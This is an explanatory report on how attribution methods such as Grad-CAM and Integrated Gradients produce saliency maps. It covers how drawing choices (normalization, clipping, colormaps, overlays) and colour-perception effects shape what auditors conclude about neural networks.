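# How the design of visualizations affects what people conclude about neural networks

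## From network values to a picture on a screen

A neural network computes with long lists of numbers, but people who check one usually look at pictures rather than the numbers themselves. For example, suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a cat and a dog "boxer". A program lays a translucent red patch over the dog, and the person viewing the image concludes that the classifier "looked at the dog". This report uses "auditor" to mean anyone who, like this viewer, must reach a conclusion about a model, such as whether it relies on the wrong evidence. The red patch depends on a calculation and about half a dozen drawing decisions, most of which are not visible on the screen.

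### What an attribution method computes

An attribution method does this calculation. It is an algorithm that scores each part of an input for its influence on the model's output. The set of scores for one input, before anyone decides how to draw them, is a saliency map. The cat-and-dog photograph comes from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a method that is now a standard choice in research with human participants. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that 57% used Grad-CAM.

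Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. In the older network VGG, the last convolutional layer holds a stack of grids, each 14 by 14 numbers. Each grid records how strongly some learned pattern (a floppy ear, say) appears at each position. The user first picks a class *c*, here "boxer". The program then computes the gradient of the class score, meaning how much the score would rise if a given number in a given grid rose slightly, and averages these gradients over all *Z* positions of grid *k*. The average is the weight of that grid:

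$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Finally it multiplies every grid by its weight, adds the grids together and replaces negative results with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are only two grids, one for floppy ears with weight 0.5 and one for whiskers with weight −0.4. At a spot on the dog's head, where the grids have values 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6. At a spot on the cat's face, where the values are 1 and 5, the sum is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5, which ReLU changes to 0. In the finished map, a spot that counted against "boxer" therefore looks the same as a spot that had no effect.

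Other methods define influence differently. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which greys out random selections of image patches, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline, usually a black image, to the image, then multiplies each pixel's total by how much that pixel changed from the baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which scores each part of the input by how much the expected output changes when that part becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the parts could become known. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations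 for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output value backwards through the network. Each layer divides the value among its inputs so that the total stays the same.

The resulting numbers mean different things, though the same shade of red can represent any of them. Integrated Gradients scores sum to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. A LIME score is a weight for a whole patch, and a Grad-CAM score belongs to a cell of a coarse grid.

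### The drawing steps

Bach and colleagues treat visualization as outside the scope of their paper and say only that one can map the scores to colours as a conventional heatmap. A heatmap is a saliency map drawn in colour. Turning the scores into a heatmap takes several steps, roughly in this order.

1. Keep or drop the sign. In layer-wise relevance propagation a positive score is evidence for the class and a negative score evidence against it. Captum, a software library for explaining models, can draw the positive scores, the negative scores, both, or their absolute values. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a test of whether maps depend on what a model has learned, drew its maps both signed and as absolute values (2018). The choice can matter a good deal. When Sundararajan and colleagues drew scores for a photograph of a retina, the rims of the lesions came out positive and the interiors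 negative, from which they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. Absolute values would have lit up rim and interior alike.

2. Normalize, which means rescaling the scores to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, before colouring them. If the program divides each map by its own maximum, the strongest point in every image gets the same shade even where the underlying scores differ drastically. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) therefore uses one divisor for a whole set of images. Signed scores bring a further choice, between a symmetric scale, which keeps zero at the middle colour, and a scale stretched from the lowest score to the highest, on which zero can land anywhere. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, the guide to another explanation library, warns that normalization can greatly change how interpretable a heatmap is. Papers do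 not always report it: according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the original saliency paper of 2013 did not disclose its method.

3. Clip, which means setting all scores beyond a chosen limit to that limit, so that they share one colour. Gradient maps tend to contain a few pixels with far higher scores than the rest, and *SmoothGrad* (2017) recommends a cap at the 99th percentile because the map may otherwise come out almost entirely black. In practice clipping often precedes the final rescaling. The recipe in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) takes absolute values, sums them over the three colour channels, caps the result at the 99th percentile and then rescales it to the range from 0 to 1. The price is that the top 1% of pixels become indistinguishable.

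4. Enlarge. A 14 by 14 map has 196 scores, and a photograph 256 pixels wide and high has 65,536 pixels. Bilinear interpolation fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring scores. The smooth outline of a red patch is the work of this step, and the network supplied no information at that level of detail.

5. Colour. A colormap is the rule that assigns a colour to each number. Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* gives pink and green as the default for Integrated Gradients, with green for positive scores, but for XRAI, a method that scores regions, the default runs from blue for the least influential to yellow for the most. There is no shared convention even for red. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, red marks evidence for a class. In the retina picture of Sundararajan and colleagues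 it marks evidence against.

6. Overlay. An overlay is a heatmap laid semi-transparently over the input image. The Kempner Institute's documentation for Overcomplete, a research library, recommends one in the rainbow colormap "jet" at 35% opacity. Alternatives include a mask, which hides everything below a threshold, and contour lines, which join points of equal score. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) also describes scaling the brightness of the photograph itself by the scores.

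7. Choose which examples to show. Nobody can look at every image in a test set. Ribeiro and colleagues call this the pick step: given a budget of, say, ten explanations, their algorithm repeatedly adds the example that brings in the most important evidence not yet on display. A developer who picks ten images by hand has also performed this step, with no rule that an auditor could check.

### Three ways a conclusion can fail

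*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) separates the content of an explanation from its visual encoding and from the viewer's perception of it. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) further divides the viewer's part into seeing the marks, making sense of them and connecting them to the model. For an audit, the important distinction is among three possible errors: the scores may be unfaithful to the model, the drawing may distort the scores, or the reader may infer more than the scores support.

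Faithfulness is the degree to which attribution scores reflect what the model used. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example of an unfaithful score. A network has one input, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the input is 2, the slope is zero, so a method based on the plain gradient gives the input a score of zero, even though changing the input to 0 would lower the output to 0. Such errors are hard to see in a picture, because red on the grass next to the dog could mean either that the classifier uses grass or that the attribution method is wrong.

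Selvaraju and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness by covering patches of an image and recording how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's scores had a rank correlation of 0.254 with those changes, against 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method. Both are far from 1, which would mean perfect agreement in order. The test itself is also doubtful because, as Sundararajan and colleagues observe of such tests, a network's score may drop simply because the altered image is unlike those it was trained on.

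A picture distorts sound scores when it suggests something they do not contain. Some methods multiply scores by pixel values, and *SmoothGrad* notes that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can then produce an edge in the final image even if the underlying map has none. Per-image normalization can also mislead when people compare maps. If the highest score is 0.9 in one map and 0.009 in another, both appear as the deepest red, and an auditor comparing the maps cannot see the hundredfold difference.

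Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate drawing. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the cat-and-dog photograph imperceptibly, so that VGG gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still covered the dog. They present this as robustness to tampering, and for locating dogs it is. But an auditor who saw only the overlay would wrongly conclude that the network had recognised a dog, when it had assigned almost all the probability to "airliner". The map shows where the evidence for a chosen class lies, and the probability of that class is a separate number.

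A related mistake is to treat overlap, which some papers call alignment, as proof of good reasoning. Overlap measures how well the highlighted area matches an object in the image. Zhao and colleagues describe a map that fits a beagle well while the model predicts "grass", so a viewer would guess the prediction wrong. Poor overlap can also mislead. Bach and colleagues found that a classifier of handwritten digits treated the blank space at the top of a "4" as strong evidence for that digit, since a closing stroke there would make it a "9". When they flipped the highest-scoring blank pixels around a "3", it turned into an "8". Those pixels mattered, so a test that rewarded only scores on the pen strokes would have marked a correct map as bad. Even a faithful map with perfect overlap is incomplete because, as Müller puts it, saliency maps show where a model attends and not what it does with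 the information.

### Judging a model and using its advice

People use heatmaps to judge a model or to judge a case with the model's help. An auditor judges whether the model is fit to deploy and whether it relies on the right evidence. A radiologist with an AI assistant uses the model's advice to judge whether a patient has a tumour. Of the 68 studies Müller sorts this way, 54% are about the AI, 40% are about the image and the rest are about both. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly distinguish trusting a model from trusting a single prediction.

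The same display can lead someone to accept a classifier's answer but reject the classifier itself. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It labels a new photograph of a wolf in snow "wolf". Someone who needs to name the animal should accept that answer, but an auditor who sees that the display highlights the snow should reject the classifier. A display that helps with one of these tasks may therefore not help with the other, and Müller's review found that benefits for the two tasks tended to arise under opposite conditions.

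Measuring success at the auditor's task takes more than a count of right answers. Suppose 20 of 100 models are faulty, and an auditor working with heatmaps calls 14 of those 20 faulty, along with 8 of the 80 sound models. The hit rate, the share of faulty models called faulty, is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound models called faulty, is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The auditor is right about 86 models in total, but someone who approved every model without checking would be right about 80.

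Suppose the auditor switches to a new colormap that makes weak scores look alarming. The hit rate rises to 90%, with 18 of the 20 faulty models caught, but the auditor also calls 40 of the 80 sound models faulty, a false-alarm rate of 50%. A study that reported only hits would record an improvement. Much of the change comes from the auditor's greater readiness to say "faulty", and calling all 100 models faulty would raise the hit rate to 100% without any inspection.

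Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If the first auditor felt 95% sure on average and was right 86% of the time, they were overconfident by 9 percentage points. Real gaps can be wider. In a heatmap experiment by Labarta and colleagues, mean confidence was 73% and mean accuracy was 51%.

Overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, is mainly a problem when people use a model's advice. Suppose each of the 100 models advises on one case, and the 20 faulty models are wrong while the others are right. A user who accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers overrelies in 75% of the cases where it was possible. The same user may also accept all 80 right answers, and so appear to use the advice very well.

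### What different kinds of evidence can show

In laboratory studies of colour, researchers ask people to read, compare or rank values on a map whose true values are known. These studies can show that a colormap makes people misjudge a difference, but not that the misjudgment would change an auditor's verdict on a model, because the tasks don't involve one.

Researchers can test a drawing setting without participants by changing it, keeping the scores the same, and measuring how the image changes. They can do this for thousands of images and isolate the effect of a single step. But these tests don't show whether viewers would reach different conclusions, since a large change in pixels may not affect any conclusion, while a small one may move the red highlighting from the dog to the grass. Automated measures of explanation quality can't replace user studies either; Müller reports that the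 two typically give different results.

Controlled experiments can show that a display changed people's judgments if they vary the display itself. Zhao and colleagues point out that most studies keep the design fixed and test how well explanations help people reason about predictions, so there is much less research on design. The choice of participants also limits what we can conclude about audits. In Müller's sample, at least 62% of the studies recruited laypeople, while 9% recruited experts in the subject of the images and 6% recruited AI experts.

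Studies of professionals come closer to real work because the participants know what a lesion or a software bug looks like. Interviews with them can reveal habits that no experimenter thought to test, such as stopping the search after the first plausible fault. But interviews have no comparison group, so they can't measure the effect of a display.

A feature is a unit or direction inside a network that responds to some pattern in the input. A feature panel is a screen that shows the feature's label, example inputs and activation statistics. A researcher can find out whether the label fits by comparing the panel with a wider sample of the feature's activations, but only a test with auditors can measure how many of them would believe a wrong label.

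## Laboratory studies of how people read colour scales

Anyone reading a heatmap has to infer the scores from the colours, or at least judge which areas score higher. Researchers in psychology and visualization have tested how well people do this with elevation maps, simulated blood flow and invented data. Their best-known advice is to avoid rainbow colormaps such as jet, a common choice for heatmaps. The evidence for this advice is more mixed than its reputation suggests, and how well a rainbow colormap works depends largely on what the viewer is trying to find out.

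### Lightness, hue and even steps

Colour has three perceptual dimensions. Hue is the difference between red and green. Lightness is how light a colour looks compared with white. Chroma is how colourful it looks, so brick red has less chroma than the red of a stop sign. The standard measure of lightness, L*, runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. For all but very dark colours it is

$$L^* = 116\left(\frac{Y}{Y_n}\right)^{1/3} - 16$$

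where *Y* is the luminance of the colour (the amount of light, weighted by the eye's sensitivity) and *Yₙ* is the luminance of white. The cube root is there because extra light makes less visible difference to a bright patch than to a dark one. A patch with only 18% of the luminance of white has an L* of about 50, halfway up the scale.

A colormap is perceptually uniform if equal steps in the data look like equal steps in colour. In *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad*, Ware, Stone and Szafir (2023) explain this through the just noticeable difference, the smallest colour difference people can detect. On a uniform scale, stretches of equal length contain equal numbers of these differences. In practice no scale is uniform under all viewing conditions, because the number also depends on the size of the coloured area, the colours around it and what the viewer's eyes have adapted to. The smaller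 a detail is, the more people depend on lightness, rather than hue or chroma, to see it.

Designers usually sort colormaps into three families. A sequential colormap runs steadily between dark and light. It may use a single hue, such as blue, or several, as in viridis, which goes from dark purple through blue and green to yellow. A diverging colormap has two hues that meet at a neutral middle, so it suits data with a meaningful midpoint, such as attribution scores that can be positive or negative. A rainbow colormap runs through the hues of the spectrum. Jet, the best-known example, goes from dark blue through cyan, green, yellow and red to dark red.

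Jet's lightness is very uneven. Take the version in Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, and calculate L* for four equally spaced scores:

| Score | Colour in jet | L* (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | blue | 32 |
| 0.375 | cyan | 90 |
| 0.625 | yellow | 95 |
| 0.875 | red | 54 |

The three steps between these scores are equal, but lightness rises by 58 points in the first, rises by 5 in the second and falls by 41 in the third. A score of 1 is a dark red with an L* of about 25, darker than the blue for a score of 0.125.

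Jet creates edges where the data have none because its lightness changes unevenly. Suppose the scores in a saliency map fall smoothly from a peak on a dog's head. In a grey scale, this looks like a soft glow. In jet, it looks like a dark red core with a bright yellow ring around it, then green, then a cyan halo that drops quickly into blue. The yellow ring and the cyan halo look like outlines, although the scores don't change abruptly there. The same unevenness also hides a real step between 0.4 and 0.6, because both values fall in the green stretch, where lightness hardly changes.

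### The bands that people see

For many years the claim that people see rainbow scales as bands rested mostly on experiments with prisms and on striking examples. Quinan, Padilla and colleagues (2019) tested it directly in *Examining Implicit Discretization in Spectral Schemes*. They drew three datasets in four colormaps and showed each participant all twelve images. The datasets were a straight ramp from low to high, a circular gradient and the elevation of the island of Hawaii. The colormaps were a traditional rainbow, jet, grey, and the Kindlmann colormap, a rainbow whose lightness rises at a steady rate. Participants counted the colour categories or boundaries they saw, then marked them on the scale with movable lines. The analysis covers 56 people.

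People marked more boundaries on all three rainbow scales than on grey. More importantly, they largely agreed on where the boundaries were, and the bands between them varied in width. In jet and the traditional rainbow, many of the marks fell at cyan and yellow, where lightness and chroma both change direction sharply. The marks on grey were spread more evenly.

People also saw bands in the Kindlmann colormap, even though its lightness increases steadily, as the usual advice recommends. Quinan and colleagues could match many of the boundaries to abrupt changes in chroma, and a few to changes in hue, but some abrupt changes produced no boundary. The bands also moved when the data changed, even between the straight ramp and the circular gradient, which contain no features of their own. The researchers could not explain or predict this movement. If an auditor compares two heatmaps by how far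 "the red part" extends, the perceived edge of red may therefore correspond to a different score in each.

Participants marked boundaries because they were instructed to look for them, and they found some in grey as well. The experiment therefore does not show that anyone mistook a band for a feature of the data. Testing whether bands lead people to wrong conclusions would require a task with right and wrong answers.

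### The artery experiment

The most quoted evidence against rainbow colour scales comes from *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis* (Borkin, Gajos and colleagues, 2011), which used simulations of endothelial shear stress, the friction of flowing blood against the artery wall. Dangerous plaque tends to form where this stress is low, so a doctor needs to find all the low regions.

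After two practice images, 21 Harvard medical students each had to mark every region of low stress in six test images. Some images showed the arteries as a 3D model that the student could rotate. Others showed them as a flat diagram, with each artery opened out and the branches arranged as a tree. Every student worked with both layouts but with only one colormap, either a rainbow or a diverging scale from red through white to black. Specialists in cardiovascular imaging had prepared the answer key.

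Students found 77% of the low-stress regions in the 2D diagrams and 56% in the 3D models. The diverging colormap raised the number found by about 47% in 2D and about 82% in 3D, relative to the rainbow colormap. The team's conference slides, which Gajos, Peters and colleagues (2011) prepared under the same title, give three absolute figures of 39%, 62% and 91%. These fit the 3D rainbow, 2D rainbow and 2D diverging conditions, since 62% multiplied by 1.47 is 91%. Multiplying 39% by 1.82 gives about 71% for the 3D diverging condition.

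| Share of low-stress regions found | Rainbow | Diverging |
|---|---|---|
| 3D model | 39% | about 71% (calculated) |
| 2D diagram | 62% | 91% |

The two rows average 55% and 76.5%, close to the published 56% and 77%, so the calculated figure is probably about right.

The students worked at a laptop in a research study, though Harvard Gazette's *A better view of heart disease* reports that the new tool raised diagnostic accuracy from 39% to 91% "in a clinical setting". Switching the colormap accounts for 29 to 32 of the 52 percentage points gained, depending on which change comes first, and flattening the arteries accounts for the other 20 to 23. The effect of colour is still very large, and it came without adding many false alarms. The students wrongly marked only six regions in total, including some with each colormap.

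After each image, the students rated how sure they were that they had found all the low regions and that the regions they had marked were really low. These ratings did not differ significantly between the two colormaps, even though the rainbow group had missed far more low regions. With only about ten students per colormap, the study could have failed to detect a moderate difference. Each student saw only one colormap and had no better picture to compare it with, like an auditor who receives a finished heatmap. With the 2D diagrams, the rainbow group also finished sooner, taking 47 seconds per image while the other group took 65.

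The reason the diverging scale did so well is less clear. Its midpoint lay near the border between low and normal stress, so the colours roughly marked the diagnostic threshold for the students. Even in the best condition, they missed some regions, mostly small ones close to that midpoint. A rainbow with a sharp change of hue at the same border might also have worked, but the experiment did not include one. An auditor can get the same help when scores have a natural dividing line, such as zero for signed scores, but Grad-CAM scores are never negative and have no such line.

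People's preferences were a poor guide to how well they could read a colour scale. Before the experiment the team interviewed ten doctors and researchers, and all but one liked the rainbow best, largely because they were used to it. They disliked the grey scale because a black-and-white picture looked to them like a raw scan, whereas they took colour as a sign that a computer had processed the data.

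### Tasks in which rainbows help

Ware, Stone and Szafir had each written against rainbow colormaps before they published a partial defence of them, an opinion article with no new experiment. They accept the three standard objections: uneven lightness, uneven steps and false bands. But they point out that in repeated experiments, people who had a colour key read values most accurately from a rainbow. Someone looking up the temperature in one town can match a distinctive orange to the key much more easily than one of many similar blues.

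They also question a popular demonstration in which a photograph of a face looks grotesque in rainbow colours. People infer the shape of a face from shading, which is lost when a colour scale scrambles lightness. A temperature map has no shading, so this problem doesn't arise. Newer rainbow scales also avoid some faults of the older ones. In Turbo, for example, lightness rises smoothly to the middle of the scale and then falls.

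The strongest experimental evidence for colourful scales comes from *Rainbows Revisited* (Reda and Szafir, 2020). Each trial showed four smooth fields of data in the same colormap. Three were random samples from one statistical model and the fourth was from a slightly different model, and participants had to pick the odd one out (25% correct by chance). Random sampling made all four fields look different, so participants had to decide which difference was more than noise. The 180 participants made 15,840 judgments with twelve colormaps.

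| Type of colormap | Correct |
|---|---|
| Rainbow | 69.1% |
| Sequential, several hues | 67.4% |
| Diverging | 66.2% |
| Sequential, one hue | 63.3% |

Reda and Szafir think that the advantage comes from colours that people can name. A viewer can hold "two red spots and a long green patch" in mind and check it against the next picture, which is harder with shades of blue. To measure this they divided each colormap *C* into eight equal steps and added up how differently people name the colours at the two ends of each step:

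$$\mathrm{CNV}(C) = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \Delta\big(C_{(i-1)/8},\, C_{i/8}\big)$$

Here Δ is close to 0 when people use the same names for both colours and close to 1 when they use different ones. The naming data came from an online survey with five million answers. This sum, called the colour name variation, explained accuracy better than the colormap's family did, but the effect is modest. Jet scores about 2 points higher than viridis, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.15 in the paper's model. Participants achieved 66.4% accuracy with viridis, so this corresponds to a gain of about three percentage points.

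Reda and Szafir used 60 further participants and four colormaps to test whether rainbows also make people report differences that do not exist, as they should if bands mislead people. In half of the trials, all four fields came from the same model, so the correct answer was that there was no difference. Higher colour name variation went with more hits, but they found no evidence that it raised the false-alarm rate. The only significant difference in false alarms was that cool-warm, a diverging blue-to-red scale that designers had introduced to replace rainbows, did worse than viridis.

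This weakens the claim that rainbow colormaps generally deceive people, but the yellow ring around the dog's head could still mislead someone. When all four pictures use the same colormap, they all have its artificial bands, and comparing the pictures may cancel the bands out. Reda and Szafir say that people could still see false features in a single image, and auditors often look at one heatmap at a time.

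A colourful scale also has a drawback, which Reda measured in three later experiments in *Rainbow Colormaps*. The first showed participants six fields at once, two of which differed from the rest. One had a different overall layout of high and low areas, and the other had the same layout but a change in one of its small bean-shaped ripples. Participants could choose only one field, so their choice showed which kind of difference stood out more. Reda had adjusted the differences beforehand so that the two kinds were about equally easy to find when each appeared alone in viridis.

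The 68 people in the analysis chose one of the two odd fields in 69% of trials. With a single-hue blue scale, half of these correct choices picked the field with the different layout. That share rose to 60% with viridis, 78% with a diverging blue-orange scale and 87% with jet. To predict the share, Reda grouped each scale's colours by name and multiplied the number of groups by the average perceptual distance between them. The blue scale has two groups and a score of 148, while jet has six groups and a score of 793.

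These four scales differ in lightness as well as in the number of nameable colours, so the second experiment kept lightness nearly the same across scales. It used three versions of cubehelix, a colormap that gets steadily lighter while it circles through the hues. With half a turn, participants chose the two kinds of odd field about equally often, but with two and a half turns, 79% of their correct choices were the field with the different layout. Nameable colours therefore seem to draw attention towards the large pattern and away from small ripples, even without jet's uneven lightness.

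If the same holds for heatmaps, jet would help an auditor notice that the scores have moved from the dog to the grass. A single-hue scale would be less likely to hide a faint patch on a watermark in the corner. But it would not make the auditor better at spotting anomalies in general, since participants with the blue scale found fewer odd fields overall.

In the third experiment, each set of six had only one odd field, and participants could switch between the blue and blue-orange scales with a key press. About half of them hardly ever did. Those who switched often were right 64% of the time, against 38% for the others, and they tended to finish on the scale that suited the difference in that trial. But participants chose whether to switch, and those who did also spent longer on each trial (23 seconds against 16), so some of the gap may reflect effort. Still, adding a second colormap takes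 an auditor almost no work.

Other studies also suggest that the effect of a rainbow scale depends on the task. Quinan and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and Heer in which people were slower and made more errors with jet when they judged which of two colours was closer to a third on the scale. They also cite work by Dasgupta and colleagues with climate scientists, who were less accurate with jet when they compared the average values of maps but more accurate when they compared differences between maps. Borkin's students did badly with a rainbow when they had to find every low region in one image, while Reda and Szafir's participants did slightly better with one than with the alternatives when they had to compare whole patterns. An audit can involve either task, so these results don't justify a blanket ban on rainbows. There is little reason, though, to use jet in particular for judging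 where the edges are in a single smooth map.

Rainbow scales also work badly for many people with colour-vision deficiency. Roughly 5% of people have trouble telling some colours apart, usually red and green. For someone who confuses red and green, a middling score and a high score in jet differ mainly in lightness, and the middling score is the lighter one. Ware and colleagues note that every form of the deficiency leaves the perception of lightness intact, so a scale that changes steadily in lightness still conveys the order of the scores. Reda suggests a blue-orange or cubehelix scale for those who also want nameable colours. The experiments did not measure the size of the problem, because the researchers excluded people with deficient colour vision.

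### What people take a colour to mean

A viewer also needs to know which end of the scale means "more". A legend can show this, but people also have their own expectations, which can conflict with the legend. Sibrel, Rathore and colleagues (2020) describe three such expectations in *The relation between color and spatial structure for interpreting colormap data visualizations*.

The dark-is-more bias is the tendency to read darker colours as larger amounts. In early studies by Cuff (1973) and McGranaghan (1989), people who saw maps without legends said that the darker regions had the larger values. Schloss and colleagues (2019) then tested the bias with legends. Participants saw a grid of coloured cells that represented sightings of alien animals, with the time of day running from left to right, and had to say whether there were more sightings early or late. The legend assigned larger numbers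 to darker colours in half of the trials and to lighter colours in the other half. Participants answered faster when darker colours represented larger numbers.

The opaque-is-more bias is the tendency to read colours that look more solid as larger amounts. It matters when part of a scale resembles the background, so that some colours look partly transparent. On a white background, dark colours look more solid, so this bias agrees with the darkness bias. The two conflict on a black background, where light colours look more solid, and Schloss and colleagues found that the opacity bias could then cancel or even reverse the darkness bias.

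Sibrel and colleagues looked for a hotspot-is-more bias, the tendency to assume that the centre of a set of concentric rings has the highest value, as on a map of a storm. They used the same invented planet and varied the legend as before, but the data now formed a dark or light hotspot on the left or right. In the first experiment, with 60 students in the analysis, people were faster when dark meant more, whether the hotspot was dark or light, and the hotspot itself had no measurable effect.

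Sibrel and colleagues suspected that participants had learned to ignore the hotspot because it marked the larger values in only half of the trials. They raised this share to 77% in a second experiment, with 30 students in the analysis. People were still faster with dark hotspots when dark meant more, but with light hotspots they were equally fast with either legend, as if the two biases had cancelled out. In two further experiments, they made the hotspots stand out more, first by increasing the contrast in lightness and then by reducing the noise in the data. The hotspot bias could then override the darkness bias, but when the hotspot marked the larger values, people always answered faster if it was dark.

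Suppose a heatmap on a dark chest X-ray uses a colormap that runs from black through red and yellow to white, with white for the highest scores. The low scores blend into the dark film and the high scores look solid, so the opacity bias favours reading a bright hotspot as "more". The hotspot bias does too, especially as peaks in heatmaps usually mark high scores. Only the darkness bias favours the opposite reading. Most viewers should therefore read the hotspot correctly, though perhaps a little more slowly than they would read a dark spot on a white page. This is an extrapolation, because Sibrel and colleagues chose colours that would not seem to vary in opacity and so never set all three biases against one another.

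If the scale is reversed so that the highest scores are the darkest, viewers would probably misread it more easily, because the peak becomes a dark patch on a dark film and may look like a hole in the heatmap. Jet has a milder version of this problem, since its highest scores are dark red and sit inside a much brighter yellow ring. The worst case is a bright hotspot that stands for low scores or for evidence against the diagnosis, because both the opacity bias and the hotspot bias would lead the viewer to the wrong answer.

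How much these biases would mislead viewers depends on whether there is a legend. In the experiments with legends, the biases showed up as differences in response time. Sibrel and colleagues excluded anyone with less than 90% correct answers, so the people they analysed nearly always got the direction right. Without a legend, viewers have little except these biases to go on, and Sibrel and colleagues note that published colormaps do not always have one.

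### From plain fields to overlays

All of these experiments used plain fields of data, in which the colour at each point depended on the data and the colormap alone. An overlay does not work like that. If its opacity is α, the program mixes two colours at every pixel:

$$\text{displayed colour} = \alpha \times \text{heatmap colour} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{photograph colour}$$

Overcomplete's documentation recommends 35% opacity. At that setting, two places in a photograph with the same score can appear as different colours, even if the colormap makes both pure yellow, (255, 255, 0) in RGB. Over a dark grey part of the photograph, with a value of 40 in each channel, the yellow becomes (115, 115, 26), a dark olive with an L* of about 47. Over a light grey part, with a value of 200, it becomes (219, 219, 130), a pale straw colour with an L* of about 86. The photograph therefore introduces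 a lightness difference of almost 40 points between identical scores, whereas the step from cyan to yellow in jet, a quarter of the whole scale, changes lightness by about 5. Neither colour appears in the legend if the legend shows the colormap at full strength.

A perceptually uniform colour scale has even steps on a blank page, but when it is blended with a photograph, the steps people see depend on what lies underneath. Small details are affected most, because people see them mainly through lightness, and at 35% opacity the photograph supplies most of the lightness. Edges in the photograph can also hide edges in the heatmap or be mistaken for them. On an X-ray, the same score will look lighter over a rib than over a lung, so the background that determines which colours look solid varies across the image.

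The effect sizes in these studies are therefore a poor guide to the effects in overlays, and measuring those requires experiments that compare different colormaps on saliency maps. The results apply more directly when the heatmap is beside the photograph instead of on top of it, because the colours then match the legend. However, the viewer has to work out by eye which part of the photograph each patch belongs to.

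## Tests without participants: how processing settings change a heatmap

Tests without participants can show when two very different models, or two very different sets of scores, produce the same picture, so that no auditor could tell them apart by looking. They can't show what an auditor would conclude from the picture.

### One grid of scores drawn in several ways

Suppose an attribution method divides a photograph of a cat and a dog into nine cells and scores each cell for its influence on the output for "boxer":

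| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Bottom | −0.40 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The centre cell covers the dog's head, the cell to its right covers the dog's shoulder, and the bottom left cell covers the cat's face. The rest is grass. Per-image normalization often subtracts the lowest score in the map and divides by the range:

$$s' = \frac{s - \min}{\max - \min}$$

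The shoulder therefore becomes (0.20 + 0.40) / 1.20 = 0.50. The next table compares this min-max rule with three alternatives for five of the cells. The symmetric scale divides every score by the largest absolute value, 0.80. The last two columns take absolute scores first, and the final one also clips them at 0.20, the 75th percentile of the nine absolute scores.

| Cell | Score | Min-max | Symmetric | Absolute | Absolute, clipped |
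|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dog's shoulder | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Grass, middle left | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Grass, bottom right | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cat's face | −0.40 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the program colours the min-max results on a scale from blue through white to red, the bottom right grass appears pale blue, as if it counted against "boxer", although it had no effect. The shoulder is the second-strongest evidence for "boxer", but it appears white, which viewers take to mean no effect. The symmetric scale avoids both mistakes because it keeps zero in the middle, where the scale is white.

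Taking absolute values makes the cat's face the second-strongest cell in the map. A viewer who doesn't know that the signs are gone could conclude that the network took the cat's face for part of a boxer. Clipping makes the faint grass on the left much easier to see by raising it from an eighth of full strength to half. But it also gives the head, the shoulder and the cat's face the same top colour, although their scores differ by up to a factor of four and the cat's face is evidence against the class. A cap at the 99th percentile has the same effects, but they are much milder.

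Suppose a second photograph gives the same pattern with every score 40 times smaller, so that the map peaks at 0.02 instead of 0.80. The top and bottom of the min-max fraction both shrink by a factor of 40, so *s'* stays the same in every cell. The two heatmaps are identical, with the same red on the dog's head. With Integrated Gradients, the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline, which is 0.72 for the first photograph and 0.018 for the second, but normalization removes this difference. A legend would reveal it only if it were marked in the original scores instead of running from 0 to 1.

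Using one range for both photographs would show the auditor how strong the evidence is in each, but would hide where the second map's scores lie. That map would reach only 2.5% of full strength, so it would look blank.

Subtracting the minimum can also create a visible pattern from tiny differences. If a map's scores range from 0.50 to 0.52, every region matters about equally, but min-max normalization stretches those scores over the whole colour scale. Dividing by the maximum alone would put every cell between 0.96 and 1, and the map would look nearly uniform.

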